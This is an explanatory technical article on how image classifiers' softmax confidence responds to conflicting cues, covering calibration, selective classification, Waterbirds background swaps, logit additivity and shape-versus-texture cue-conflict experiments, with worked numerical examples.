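# Cue-conflict and background-swap experiments on the confidence of image classifiers

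## What a classifier's confidence is and how a conflicting cue tests it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "landbird" or "waterbird". Most are neural networks that engineers fit to a large collection of labelled pictures. With each answer, they produce a number that people read as how sure the classifier is. Researchers use cue-conflict and background-swap experiments to study what changes that number. They take an object that usually appears with a particular background or texture and replace that background or texture, for example by pasting a forest bird onto a seascape or filling a cat's outline with elephant skin. They then check how much the answer and the number depend on the object and how much on the replacement.

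### Logits, softmax and confidence

The final layer of the network computes one raw score for each class. This score is the logit, and it can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Softmax raises *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by their total to get each class's share. The class with the largest share is the prediction. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) follow the usual convention and take that largest share as the classifier's confidence.

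Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the logits 2 for cat, 1 for fox and 0 for elephant. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11, so the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The prediction is "cat" with a confidence of 0.67, and the logit gap (the difference between the two highest logits) is 1. Doubling all three logits keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence to 0.87. Adding 10 to all three doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor $e^{10}$ cancels. The probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the logits, so a picture that resembles none of the classes can still get a high confidence. For example, logits of −8, −12 and −12 give a confidence of 0.96.

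With two classes, the logit gap alone determines the confidence. A gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 4 gives 0.98. With more classes, the other logits matter too. For example, logits of 2, 1 and −5 have the same gap as the cat photograph but give a confidence of 0.73. In practice, the other logits often make little difference. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, found that on a set of pictures in 60 classes the gap and the logarithm of the confidence ranked images almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

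Sahoo and colleagues call the logit gap the "margin", but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) uses that word for a confidence score that is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong. For two classes, the score before the sign is applied is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is half the logit gap. It is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and about 1 at 0.88. A large negative margin in this sense is a confident mistake. Sahoo and colleagues' margin can't be negative, so "signed margin" is a safer name for Jones and colleagues' score. Some models have no softmax probabilities. SigLIP, a model that matches images to captions, learned from a separate yes-or-no loss on each image-caption pair, so Sahoo and colleagues used its raw logits.

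### Ranking, abstaining and calibration

People use confidence to decide what to do with an answer. Guo and colleagues say that a diagnostic network should pass a patient to human doctors when its confidence is low, and that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its object detector cannot confidently tell whether the road is clear. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the general version, a selective classifier, as a classifier with a confidence score and a threshold. It answers when the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. Its coverage is the fraction of images it answers. A popular score is the largest softmax probability. For this purpose, the score only has to rank the images by how likely their answers are to be right, so it makes no difference whether the top image gets 0.99 or 0.80.

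A classifier is calibrated if, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 are right. Researchers measure how far a classifier falls short with the expected calibration error. They sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of images. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network's average confidence was much higher than its accuracy on a standard set of small photographs, while the two were about equal for an older 5-layer network. They recommend temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant, the reverse of the doubling in the cat example. This improves calibration but, as Rabanser and Papernot showed, does little to improve the ranking of predictions by confidence, so confident errors mostly stay near the top.

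Calibration is a property of a set of images, and it depends on which set. It doesn't apply to a single answer, which is either right or wrong. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that a forecaster who always announces the average rate is perfectly calibrated but quite uninformative. They also describe a disease predictor that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history, who are too few to show up in the overall error. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, explain that cases with different true probabilities can share one confidence score, which may then be correct on average but far off for each case.

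### A landbird over water

Suppose a classifier has to label pictures of birds as "landbird" or "waterbird", and one picture shows a woodpecker over a lake. The woodpecker is the object evidence, since the task defines the label by the bird. A cue is any property of the image that a classifier can use to predict the label, so the bill and the lake are both cues. The lake is a spurious cue because it usually accompanies the label "waterbird" in the training pictures but isn't part of what makes a bird a waterbird.

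A network that relies on such a cue has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use the word for decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position rather than shape. No test that kept the original pairing of shape and position could have revealed this, which is why experimenters break such pairings.

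The woodpecker over the lake belongs to a minority group, a set of images that are rare in training and whose spurious cue conflicts with the label. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land and water scenes. According to *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), the Waterbirds training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

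These counts show how calibration can hide a failure. Of the 1,241 training pictures with water, 85% show waterbirds, and of the 3,554 with land, 98% show landbirds. Suppose a classifier ignores the bird and outputs "waterbird, 0.85" for every water scene and "landbird, 0.98" for every land scene. On pictures mixed in the training proportions, it is right 95% of the time and perfectly calibrated. But it is wrong on every picture in the minority groups, and its most confident errors fall on the rarest group, waterbirds on land. Real networks do better but show a similar pattern. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports that a standard network trained on Waterbirds reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% on its worst group. These accuracies don't show how confident the network was in its errors.

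### Five ways to separate the object from the cue

The experiments differ mainly in what the experimenter holds fixed.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures by style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the texture of another. They used only source pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. The two competing classes and, roughly, the object's outline stay fixed, but the strength of each cue varies. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that style transfer offers no control over the mixture, so one cue often overwhelms the other, as when a bear's shape disappears under the texture of clocks. Calling texture "spurious" also assumes a view of what the task is, since fur is part of a cat, whereas a lake is not part of a woodpecker.

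A background swap changes the scene behind an object but keeps the object's pixels the same and, in careful versions, its position and size. Cutting and pasting leaves marks, such as hard edges or mismatched light, that could shift the scores even if the new scene did not. A drop in confidence after a swap is therefore hard to interpret without a matched control. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues pasted every object onto a background from its own class and onto one from a random class, then compared the results. Sahoo and colleagues likewise compared each swap between land and water with a swap between two scenes of the same type. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) also uses matched controls.

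Some experiments compare groups of existing, unedited test images, sorted by label and cue. Jones and colleagues did this with hair colour and gender in photographs of celebrities, among other datasets. Only the trained classifier is the same across groups. The photographs of landbirds on water might be blurrier than those of landbirds on land, or include species that are harder to classify, so a difference in confidence between groups is an association and may have several causes.

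Some experiments show the cue without the object, so any confidence must come from the rest of the picture. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) tested bird classifiers on plain land and water scenes. Xiao and colleagues instead removed the object from its own photograph, either blacking it out or covering it with a tile of background. Given an empty lake, a two-class bird classifier should output probabilities close to 0.5, because neither class is correct but the softmax probabilities must add up to 1. Removal can be incomplete, since a blacked-out object keeps its silhouette and an erased one may still be detectable from its shadow. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* ran an object detector over 100 pictures from which an object had been erased, and the detector still found the object in 20.

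An experimenter can strengthen the cue gradually by varying one quantity, such as its area or opacity, and measure how the classifier's scores change. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which networks classified increasingly by shape as the texture behind the object faded. Ideally, the evidence from the object stays constant throughout. A texture laid over the entire picture breaks that condition, because a denser overlay also hides more of the object.

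### The chosen class and its probability

A study may record the classifier's top class, the probability assigned to that class, or the probabilities assigned to every class. Many of the best-known results use only the top class. Xiao and colleagues report accuracy, and the main result of the texture experiment by Geirhos and colleagues is the share of answers that matched the texture or the shape.

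A classifier can follow a cue very often with almost any level of confidence. Suppose we test two classifiers, whose only classes are "cat" and "elephant", on 100 pictures of cats in elephant skin. The first assigns "elephant" a probability of 0.51 every time, so it always follows the texture but with hardly any confidence. The second assigns "elephant" 0.99 on 60 pictures and "cat" 0.99 on the other 40, so it follows the texture much less often but is far more confident when it does. With a thousand classes, the chosen class could in principle have a probability barely above 0.001.

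An illustration in the texture study shows what the full probabilities add to a count of choices. A standard network gave a patch of elephant skin an 81.4% probability of being an Indian elephant, and gave a cat in elephant skin 63.9%. A count would record "Indian elephant" for both pictures and miss the 17.5-point fall in confidence. For the second picture, the network also gave 26.4% to "indri", a kind of lemur, and 9.6% to "black swan", which left about a tenth of a percent for all other classes, including the cats. So the conflict lowered the network's confidence in the texture's class without visibly raising its confidence in the shape's class. This is one picture, chosen for display, and is weak evidence about the other 1,279.

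Summaries of these choices can also mislead. The usual measure of shape bias divides the number of answers that match the shape by the number that match either cue. Kim and colleagues note that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers therefore gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, although 90% of the first network's answers match neither cue. They also criticise scoring only a preselected set of classes. If a network's top three classes are rabbit, cat and dog, in that order, excluding rabbit changes the answer to "cat". It would also inflate the confidence if the remaining probabilities were rescaled. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, "cat" would rise from 0.3 to 0.6 for the same picture.

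### Intensity and reliability

When we say that a classifier's confidence follows the strength of a cue, "strength" can mean intensity or reliability. Cue intensity is how much of the cue is in the picture, for instance how large or opaque it is. Cue reliability is how often the cue agreed with the label during training. A cue can be high in one and low in the other, so even a thin strip of sea can be very reliable.

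In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) separately varied how often a texture matched the label in training and how strongly it was overlaid. They laid textures over photographs in ten classes, set the probability of a match while fitting simple classifiers on top of fixed networks, and repeated the experiment at several overlay strengths. When the texture had matched the label only at the chance rate of 10%, raising the overlay strength from 0.15 to 0.50 increased the share of texture-following answers on conflict pictures from 3.3% to 5.6%. When the texture had always matched, the same change increased the share from 60.3% to 90.3%. Overlay strength had a large effect only when the texture had been a useful cue in training. These figures measure which class the classifiers chose, so they don't show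 what happens to confidence.

Hermann and colleagues draw a related distinction between predictivity, which is their term for reliability, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract a cue from its input. A cue that covers many pixels is more available. In their experiments, which also scored decisions, networks could rely more on an available cue than on a more reliable one. Availability concerns the pictures a network learns from, whereas intensity can differ between two test pictures shown to the same trained classifier.

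The distinction between a cue's reliability and its intensity affects what would count as a fault. The imaginary background-only classifier gave water a confidence of 0.85 and land 0.98 only because of their reliability, and it would have given a puddle the same confidence as an ocean. Confidence that matches reliability is well calibrated on pictures like those in training, but it does harm when the backgrounds no longer go with the same birds. A classifier whose confidence rises with the amount of water, while the bird stays the same, is responding to intensity. It may have learned this from the training data too, if pictures with more water contained waterbirds more often. An experimenter can test for a response to intensity on a finished classifier by editing one picture at a time, but has to retrain at least part of the classifier to vary reliability.

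## How evidence from the object and from the cue adds up in one score

A classifier that used only the background would assign the same confidence to an image of a woodpecker over a lake as to an image of the empty lake. Most trained networks also use the bird, so their confidence depends on how the two kinds of evidence combine. In a typical image network, they combine in the last layer, if not earlier, and that layer only computes a weighted sum.

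### A weighted sum of features

The earlier layers of a network turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, $h_1, \dots, h_d$. ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers, produces 2,048 of them. To compute the logit of class $k$, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and then adds a constant:

$$z_k = w_{k1}h_1 + w_{k2}h_2 + \dots + w_{kd}h_d + b_k$$

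With two classes, the difference between the logits is also a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one feature is large when the picture contains a chisel-shaped bill, and another is large when it contains ripples. If the bill adds 1.4 in favour of "landbird" and the ripples add 2.9 in favour of "waterbird", the logits differ by 1.5 in favour of "waterbird", which gives a confidence of about 82%. A poor view of a duck with no visible background could produce the same difference, so you can't tell from the output that the features favoured different classes.

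### Two independent cues

Probability theory gives the ideal size of each contribution. The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For a two-class softmax classifier, the log-odds are the difference between the two logits.

Let $b$ be what the classifier can read from the bird and $s$ what it can read from the scene. Bayes' rule gives the odds of "waterbird" ($W$) against "landbird" ($L$):

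$$\frac{P(W \mid b, s)}{P(L \mid b, s)} = \frac{P(b, s \mid W)}{P(b, s \mid L)} \times \frac{P(W)}{P(L)}$$

Now assume that the two readings are independent given the class. Among waterbirds, for instance, the ones that are hard to recognise are then no more likely than the others to appear over land. The first ratio on the right splits into one ratio for the bird and one for the scene. If the classes are also equally common, the last ratio is 1, and each of the other two equals the odds that its cue would give alone. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

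$$\text{log-odds}(b, s) = \text{log-odds}(b) + \text{log-odds}(s)$$

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves a rule for adding the log-odds from the object and the cue when classes differ in size. The rule subtracts the log-odds of the class frequencies once, because both terms include them and the sum would otherwise count them twice.

A cue that is right with probability $\lambda$ contributes $\ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$ to the score. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), this is also the best output under the standard training loss for a model that sees only the spurious cue, so training pushes a network towards it. A background that is right 95% of the time contributes ln 19 = 2.94, and a reading of the bird that is right 80% of the time contributes ln 4 = 1.39. When they agree, the total is 4.33 and the confidence is 98.7%, compared with 95% from the background alone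 and 80% from the bird alone. When they conflict, the score favours the background's class by 1.56, which gives that class a confidence of 82.6% even though it is wrong if the bird was read correctly.

The Waterbirds training set comes very close to these figures. About 95% of the birds of each type have the matching background, so water is 19 times as common behind waterbirds as behind landbirds and adds 2.94 to the log-odds of "waterbird". But landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 3.3 to 1, which shifts the score of every picture by 1.20 towards "landbird". From the background alone, the log-odds are therefore 2.94 − 1.20 = 1.74 for "waterbird" on water and 2.94 + 1.20 = 4.14 for "landbird" on land. These convert to probabilities of 0.85 and 0.98, so the background-only classifier in the previous section gave the correct outputs.

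### Correct until the correlation breaks

In the balanced example, the confidences are exactly calibrated for pictures like those in training. Out of 10,000 such pictures, both readings are right in 7,600, only the background in 1,900, only the bird in 400, and neither in 100. The readings conflict in the 2,300 pictures where only one is right, and the background is right in 1,900 of these, or 82.6%. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* likewise proves, for normally distributed features, that the best classifier for a given training environment uses any informative cue, including unstable ones.

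Because 2.94 is more than 1.39, this classifier always chooses the background's class. The bird changes only the confidence, which ranges from 82.6% to 98.7%. A study that recorded only the chosen class would miss this effect.

Suppose we test the classifier on pictures in which the background matches the bird only half the time. It gives any picture the same output as before, but the answers it gives with 82.6% confidence are now right only 20% of the time, and those it gives with 98.7% confidence are right 80% of the time.

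*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports a simulation of such a break. A stable cue was right 75% of the time in both training sets and the test set, while an unstable cue was right 95% of the time in one training set, 70% in the other and 10% in the test set. The stable cue shifts the score by 1.10. The unstable cue, which was right 82.5% of the time on average in training, shifts it by 1.55, so a classifier that adds the two should always follow the unstable cue and be right on 10% of the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 9.9%. This is consistent with the network adding the two cues but doesn't confirm it, since a network that ignored the stable cue would have scored the same.

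### Three patterns of confidence

Confidence could respond to a conflict in at least three ways. It could depend on the cue alone, depend on the summed evidence from the cue and the object, or drop to near 50% whenever the two disagree. The table uses the reliabilities from the example. Each percentage is the probability of the class that the background suggests, or of the bird class if there is no background.

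| Pattern | Agreement | Conflict | Background only | Bird only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the cue alone | 95% | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Follows the sum | 98.7% | 82.6% | 95% | 80% |
| Unsure in a conflict | 98.7% | about 50% | 95% | 80% |

High confidence on an empty lake fits all three patterns, so cue-only pictures are informative mainly when compared with the other pictures. If confidence follows the cue alone, adding a bird of either type makes no difference. If it follows the sum, a waterbird raises the confidence in "waterbird" and a landbird lowers it. A large margin can therefore reflect agreement between object and background as well as evidence about the object, as Sahoo and colleagues note. The third pattern differs from both of the others only when bird and background conflict, where confidence falls further than the bird's own evidence can explain.

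A classifier that adds evidence from the object and the cue in one score can still give a confidence near 50% on conflict pictures, because the two cancel when they are equally strong. An experimenter therefore needs to know how strong each one is alone. Averages can also mislead. If half the conflict pictures get 99% for "waterbird" and the other half get 99% for "landbird", the average probability of "waterbird" is 50%, even though the classifier's confidence is 99% on every picture.

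High confidence can also hide the effect of the object. Evidence adds in log-odds, so its effect on the probability depends on the starting point. A bird that contradicts the background and lowers the log-odds by 1.39 reduces a confidence of 95% to 83%. If the background alone contributes log-odds of 10, the same bird reduces the confidence only from 99.995% to 99.98%, and someone reading rounded probabilities would conclude that the classifier follows the background alone. Experiments that record logits avoid this problem.

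### Why the surest answers can be the wrong ones

The example gave the object evidence a fixed strength, but in practice it varies between pictures because some birds are large and sharp while others are half hidden. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) models this with two normally distributed features, one for the object and one for the cue. On average, both features point to the right class, except in the minority group, where the cue points to the wrong one.

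In a simplified version, the cue has a constant strength. We measure evidence as half the log-odds, the scale that Jones and colleagues use for their signed margin, so a score of 1 means a probability of 0.88. The object evidence for the right class is normal with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The cue is worth 2, which is the correct weight for a cue that is right 98% of the time. In the minority group, the cue counts against the right class, so the signed score is normal with a mean of 1 − 2 = −1.

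The classifier is right on a minority picture when the score is above zero, which requires object evidence of more than 2 and happens in 16% of these pictures. If the classifier answers only when its score is at least 1 away from zero, a correct answer requires object evidence of at least 3. That is two standard deviations above the mean, and only 2.3% of minority pictures have that much. A wrong answer requires object evidence of 1 or less, which half of them have. Accuracy on the pictures it answers is therefore 2.3 / (2.3 + 50), or about 4%. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 reduces accuracy to below 1%.

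The threshold fails on minority pictures because their scores are uncertain only when the object evidence nearly balances the cue, which requires a clearer bird than average. Abstaining on uncertain pictures therefore removes 14 of every 16 correct answers but only 34 of every 84 wrong ones.

This does not show in the overall accuracy, which the threshold raises from 98.2% to 99.0% if 98% of pictures are in the majority, where the cue and the object support the same class. Jones and colleagues prove, for normal distributions and a wider family of symmetric ones, that a higher threshold lowers a group's accuracy if it started below 50% and raises it otherwise. They observed such a fall in one group of celebrity photographs. With a cue worth only 0.5, accuracy in our minority group would start at 69%, and the threshold of 1 would raise it to 82%. So a spurious cue makes the most confident answers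 in this group less accurate only if it outweighs the evidence from a typical object.

### Networks that add up patches

These examples assume that networks add their evidence. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built networks that do so by design. Their BagNets, a variant of ResNet-50, score each small square patch of an image separately for every class, then average each class's scores over all patches to get its logit. The arrangement of the patches has no effect, so a picture of five loose wheels would contain more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

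A BagNet that used patches of 33 by 33 pixels, from pictures 224 pixels wide, ranked the right class among its top five 87.6% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The patches with the highest scores for "tench", a large fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. The fingers and the fish both add to the logit for "tench". But the BagNets didn't use everything that appeared with an object, and largely ignored the forest in a picture of a deer.

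Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks add up evidence from different parts of a picture. They greyed out patches spaced across the picture, one at a time and then all together, and measured how much the logit changed. In an additive network, the separate changes sum to the joint change. For VGG-16, an older network, the sum and the joint change were strongly correlated when the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart. The correlation was weaker for deeper and more accurate networks, in which the effect of one patch depended more on the rest of the picture. Correlation is a lenient test of additivity, because it would be perfect even if every joint change were half the sum. The patches also fell on objects and backgrounds alike, so the experiment tests additivity between distant parts of a picture more than between object and cue.

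Many ordinary networks do contain an exact sum, however. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, points out that if a network averages its features over a grid of positions and then applies a linear last layer, each logit equals the average of the logits that the last layer would give at each position. Suppose a woodpecker fills 9 cells of a 49-cell grid and water fills the other 40. Each bird cell favours "landbird" by 4, and each water cell favours "waterbird" by 2. The average favours "waterbird" by 0.9, although the evidence in each bird cell is twice as strong as in each water cell.

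Something similar may explain many errors on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that standard classifiers usually misclassify. A ResNet-50 classified 7.2% of them correctly, but in 38.9% the right class scored highest in at least one cell. The second figure makes the network look better than it is, because each picture has many cells and only one has to be correct.

### Birds outweighed by their backgrounds

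In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested the bird and its background separately. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the pictures. On the usual test pictures, accuracy in the worst group fell from 91.9% to 73.8% to 38.4% as the match rate rose. When the same birds were shown on plain grey, worst-group accuracy was about 94% for all three networks, including the one trained only on matching backgrounds. That network could therefore recognise the birds, but on the usual pictures the background often outweighed them.

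In the appendix, Kirichenko and colleagues test addition directly by giving a trained network each test picture in three forms: the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The sum of the bird's and background's logits closely approximated the whole picture's logit, which they call "logit additivity". The whole picture's logit correlated more strongly with the bird's logit than with the background's. This is the best evidence for the additive account, but it covers one network on one dataset, Waterbirds, and they show it in scatter plots without reporting the size of the error. Waterbirds is also a favourable case for additivity, because its makers pasted birds onto separately photographed scenes.

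If the main problem is the weights in the sum, changing only those weights should help. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the features of a network trained on the standard Waterbirds dataset and retrained its last layer on about 500 pictures, with all four groups equally represented. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a cue that is usually right gets less weight.

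They also reversed the task, so that networks had to name the background and the bird was the spurious cue. When birds and backgrounds matched perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. With a perfect match, both tasks give equivalent labels to the same kinds of picture, so we can treat the two results as describing one classifier. That classifier would have followed the background in about 62% of one type of conflict picture and the bird in about 64% of the other. The two cues therefore seem to have similar weight, which contradicts the idea that backgrounds dominate in general. But all these results are accuracies, and only the test of additivity recorded logits.

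### Where the sum is only an approximation

Sometimes a network has very little object evidence to add. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a photograph of a car or truck, and the vehicle determined the label. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, the network was wrong on every picture in its worst group, and even refitting the last layer didn't reliably recover the vehicle. Pretraining on ImageNet, which includes many birds, helped the Waterbirds networks. Without it, worst-group accuracy was 6.9%, and refitting the last layer raised it only to 53.9%. When a network has so little object evidence, its confidence should depend almost entirely on the cue.

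A sum over positions doesn't cleanly separate object from background, because features at one position can contain information from elsewhere in the picture. This is especially true in transformers, whose attention layers combine information from distant regions. In two transformer-based networks, Karjauv found that at least one background cell favoured the object's class in 89% and 90% of pictures. When he hid the object, these figures fell to 36% and 38%, so much of the evidence in the background cells had come from the object. Hiding part of a picture can also create evidence. In one picture of a spider on its web, covering the spider changed some web cells from "spider web" to "garden spider". This didn't happen when an image generator erased the spider, so the mask itself seems to have caused the change.

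How additive embeddings are depends on the type of network. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) pasted objects onto random scenes 300,000 times and compared each composite's embedding, the list of features a network produces for it, with the sum of the embeddings of its parts. A similarity of 1 means that the two point in exactly the same direction. SigLIP 2, a later version of SigLIP, scored about 0.9, and CLIP, another model that matches images to captions, scored about 0.8. Networks trained on ImageNet labels, the type that most cue-conflict experiments use, scored only 0.63 to 0.75. These scores may overstate additivity, because the embeddings of natural images all point in roughly similar directions. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) found that sums of object parts explained 75% to 84% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings of scenes with several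 objects.

The remainder can include an interaction, which is an effect that the object and scene have only in combination. Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, argue that CLIP's training strengthens this interaction for pairs that often occur together, such as a gull and the sea, and leaves it weak for unfamiliar pairs. If so, replacing a familiar background with an unfamiliar one would lower the score of the object's class by more than the two backgrounds' separate contributions predict, because the interaction would also add less to the score.

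## Images with the shape of one object and the texture of another

In Waterbirds, the bird and its background occupy different parts of the picture. Shape and texture are harder to separate because the same pixels can show both, as with the fur inside a cat's outline. Geirhos and colleagues kept the outline of one object and gave the whole picture the texture of another. Their experiment is the best-known evidence that networks classify by texture, but it counted the classes that networks chose and did not measure their confidence. The evidence on confidence comes mostly from smaller experiments, and in some of them the networks gave the texture's class very little probability.

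### Making 1,280 conflict pictures

Geirhos and colleagues chose 16 everyday categories, such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. For each category they collected ten photographs, each showing one object on a white background, and three pictures of its texture, which gave 160 objects and 48 textures. The texture of an animal was a close-up of its skin or fur. A bottle has no distinctive surface, so they used a photograph of many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly, so the networks could recognise every texture without its object.

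The style-transfer algorithm uses a trained network to combine an object photograph with a texture picture. It adjusts the pixels of an image step by step until the image's features match those of the photograph at each position and the correlations between its features match those of the texture picture. These correlations are totals over the whole picture, so they describe what a surface looks like but not where anything is.

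The experimenters made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in total. In 80 of them, the shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture. They excluded these from the analysis, leaving 1,200 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted.

Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of visual noise. They had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. The networks choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so Geirhos and colleagues mapped those classes to the 16 categories. For example, "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

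### People chose shape and networks chose texture

Counting only answers that matched the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose the texture: 82.8% of the time for VGG-16, 77.9% for ResNet-50, 68.8% for GoogLeNet and 57.1% for AlexNet. Another ten people still often chose the shape when the experimenters told them to ignore it and click on the texture.

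To test whether the networks' preference came from their training pictures, Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, an object's texture no longer indicates its class. A ResNet-50 trained on it chose shape in 81% of the answers that matched either shape or texture, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary photographs. The repainting seems to have removed the information in small patches. A BagNet that used 9-by-9-pixel patches ranked the right class in its top five 70.0% of the time on ImageNet, but only 10.0% of the time when trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet.

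This change fits the idea that networks weight a cue by its reliability, since the painting styles were unrelated to the classes. But we can't tell from these shares whether the retrained network gave its shape answers high probability or only slightly more than the alternatives.

### Answers that match neither cue

The shares also leave out every answer that matched neither the class of the shape nor that of the texture. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

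Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, repeated the test with a ResNet-50 and reported how often its answer matched either the shape or the texture. It matched one or the other in 65.8% of the pictures, and 78.6% of those answers matched the texture. Of all the pictures, the answer therefore matched the texture in 52%, the shape in 14% and neither in 34%.

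Even that understates how often networks miss both cues, because the procedure ignores every class outside the 16 categories. Kim and colleagues counted answers with and without this restriction for a range of convolutional networks, which build their features from small neighbouring areas. All four of the original networks are of this type. With the restriction, the networks' top answers matched the texture in 30% of the pictures and the shape in 20%. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 21% matched the texture and 4% the shape, so about three quarters matched neither.

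This limits how confident the networks can have been in the texture. When the top class lies outside the texture's category, no class inside that category can have a probability above 50%, because the top class's probability is at least as high. The average network in this comparison chose a class outside the texture's category for 79% of the pictures, so it could have been highly confident in a class that fits the texture on only about a fifth of them. The networks may still have been highly confident in unrelated classes, which a count of choices can't rule out.

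### The elephant-skinned cat

Geirhos and colleagues give softmax probabilities for only one conflict image, a cat with elephant skin. Their ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant" for this image, almost as high as the 71.1% it assigned to "tabby" for the original photograph of the cat.

The fall from 81.4% for the skin alone seems to come from a change in the texture rather than from the cat's shape. Nearly all of the lost probability went to "indri", a lemur, which had started at 10.3%. The odds of elephant against indri fell from about 8 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. The repainted skin seems to have been a less clear example of elephant skin, which made the network less confident about which texture it was.

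Geirhos and colleagues published their pictures, and the networks are also public, so anyone could calculate the probabilities for all 1,280 pictures. But later studies that reuse the pictures have mostly kept counting choices instead of reporting probabilities. Wolff and Wolff report shares of answers, and Kim and colleagues report accuracy and a score based on ranks.

### Forty textured silhouettes

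Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, did record probabilities, but on a smaller set of pictures. They took 40 silhouettes, half of animals and half of manufactured objects, and filled only the inside of each with the surface of a different object. One was a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball, and another was a camel with zebra stripes. They ran VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, on the pictures and recorded the probabilities it gave to the shape's class and the texture's class out of all 1,000 classes.

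| | 20 artifacts | 20 animals |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the shape's class | 17.90% | 1.75% |
| Average probability of the texture's class | 3.22% | 3.73% |
| Pictures in which the shape's class scored higher | 14 | 3 |
| Average rank of the shape's class | 86.7 | 330.5 |
| Average rank of the texture's class | 250.0 | 65.3 |

The top answer was the texture's class for 4 of the 40 pictures and the shape's class for 5. Baker and colleagues say the right class usually gets a confidence of 90% or more for ordinary photographs.

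With averages this low, few pictures can have received a high probability for the texture's class. The probabilities of the texture's class add up to 64% over the 20 artifacts and 75% over the 20 animals, so no picture can have received more than 75% for its texture, and at most one in each group can have received more than 50%. If a conflicting texture generally made networks confident in the texture's class, these totals would be many times higher.

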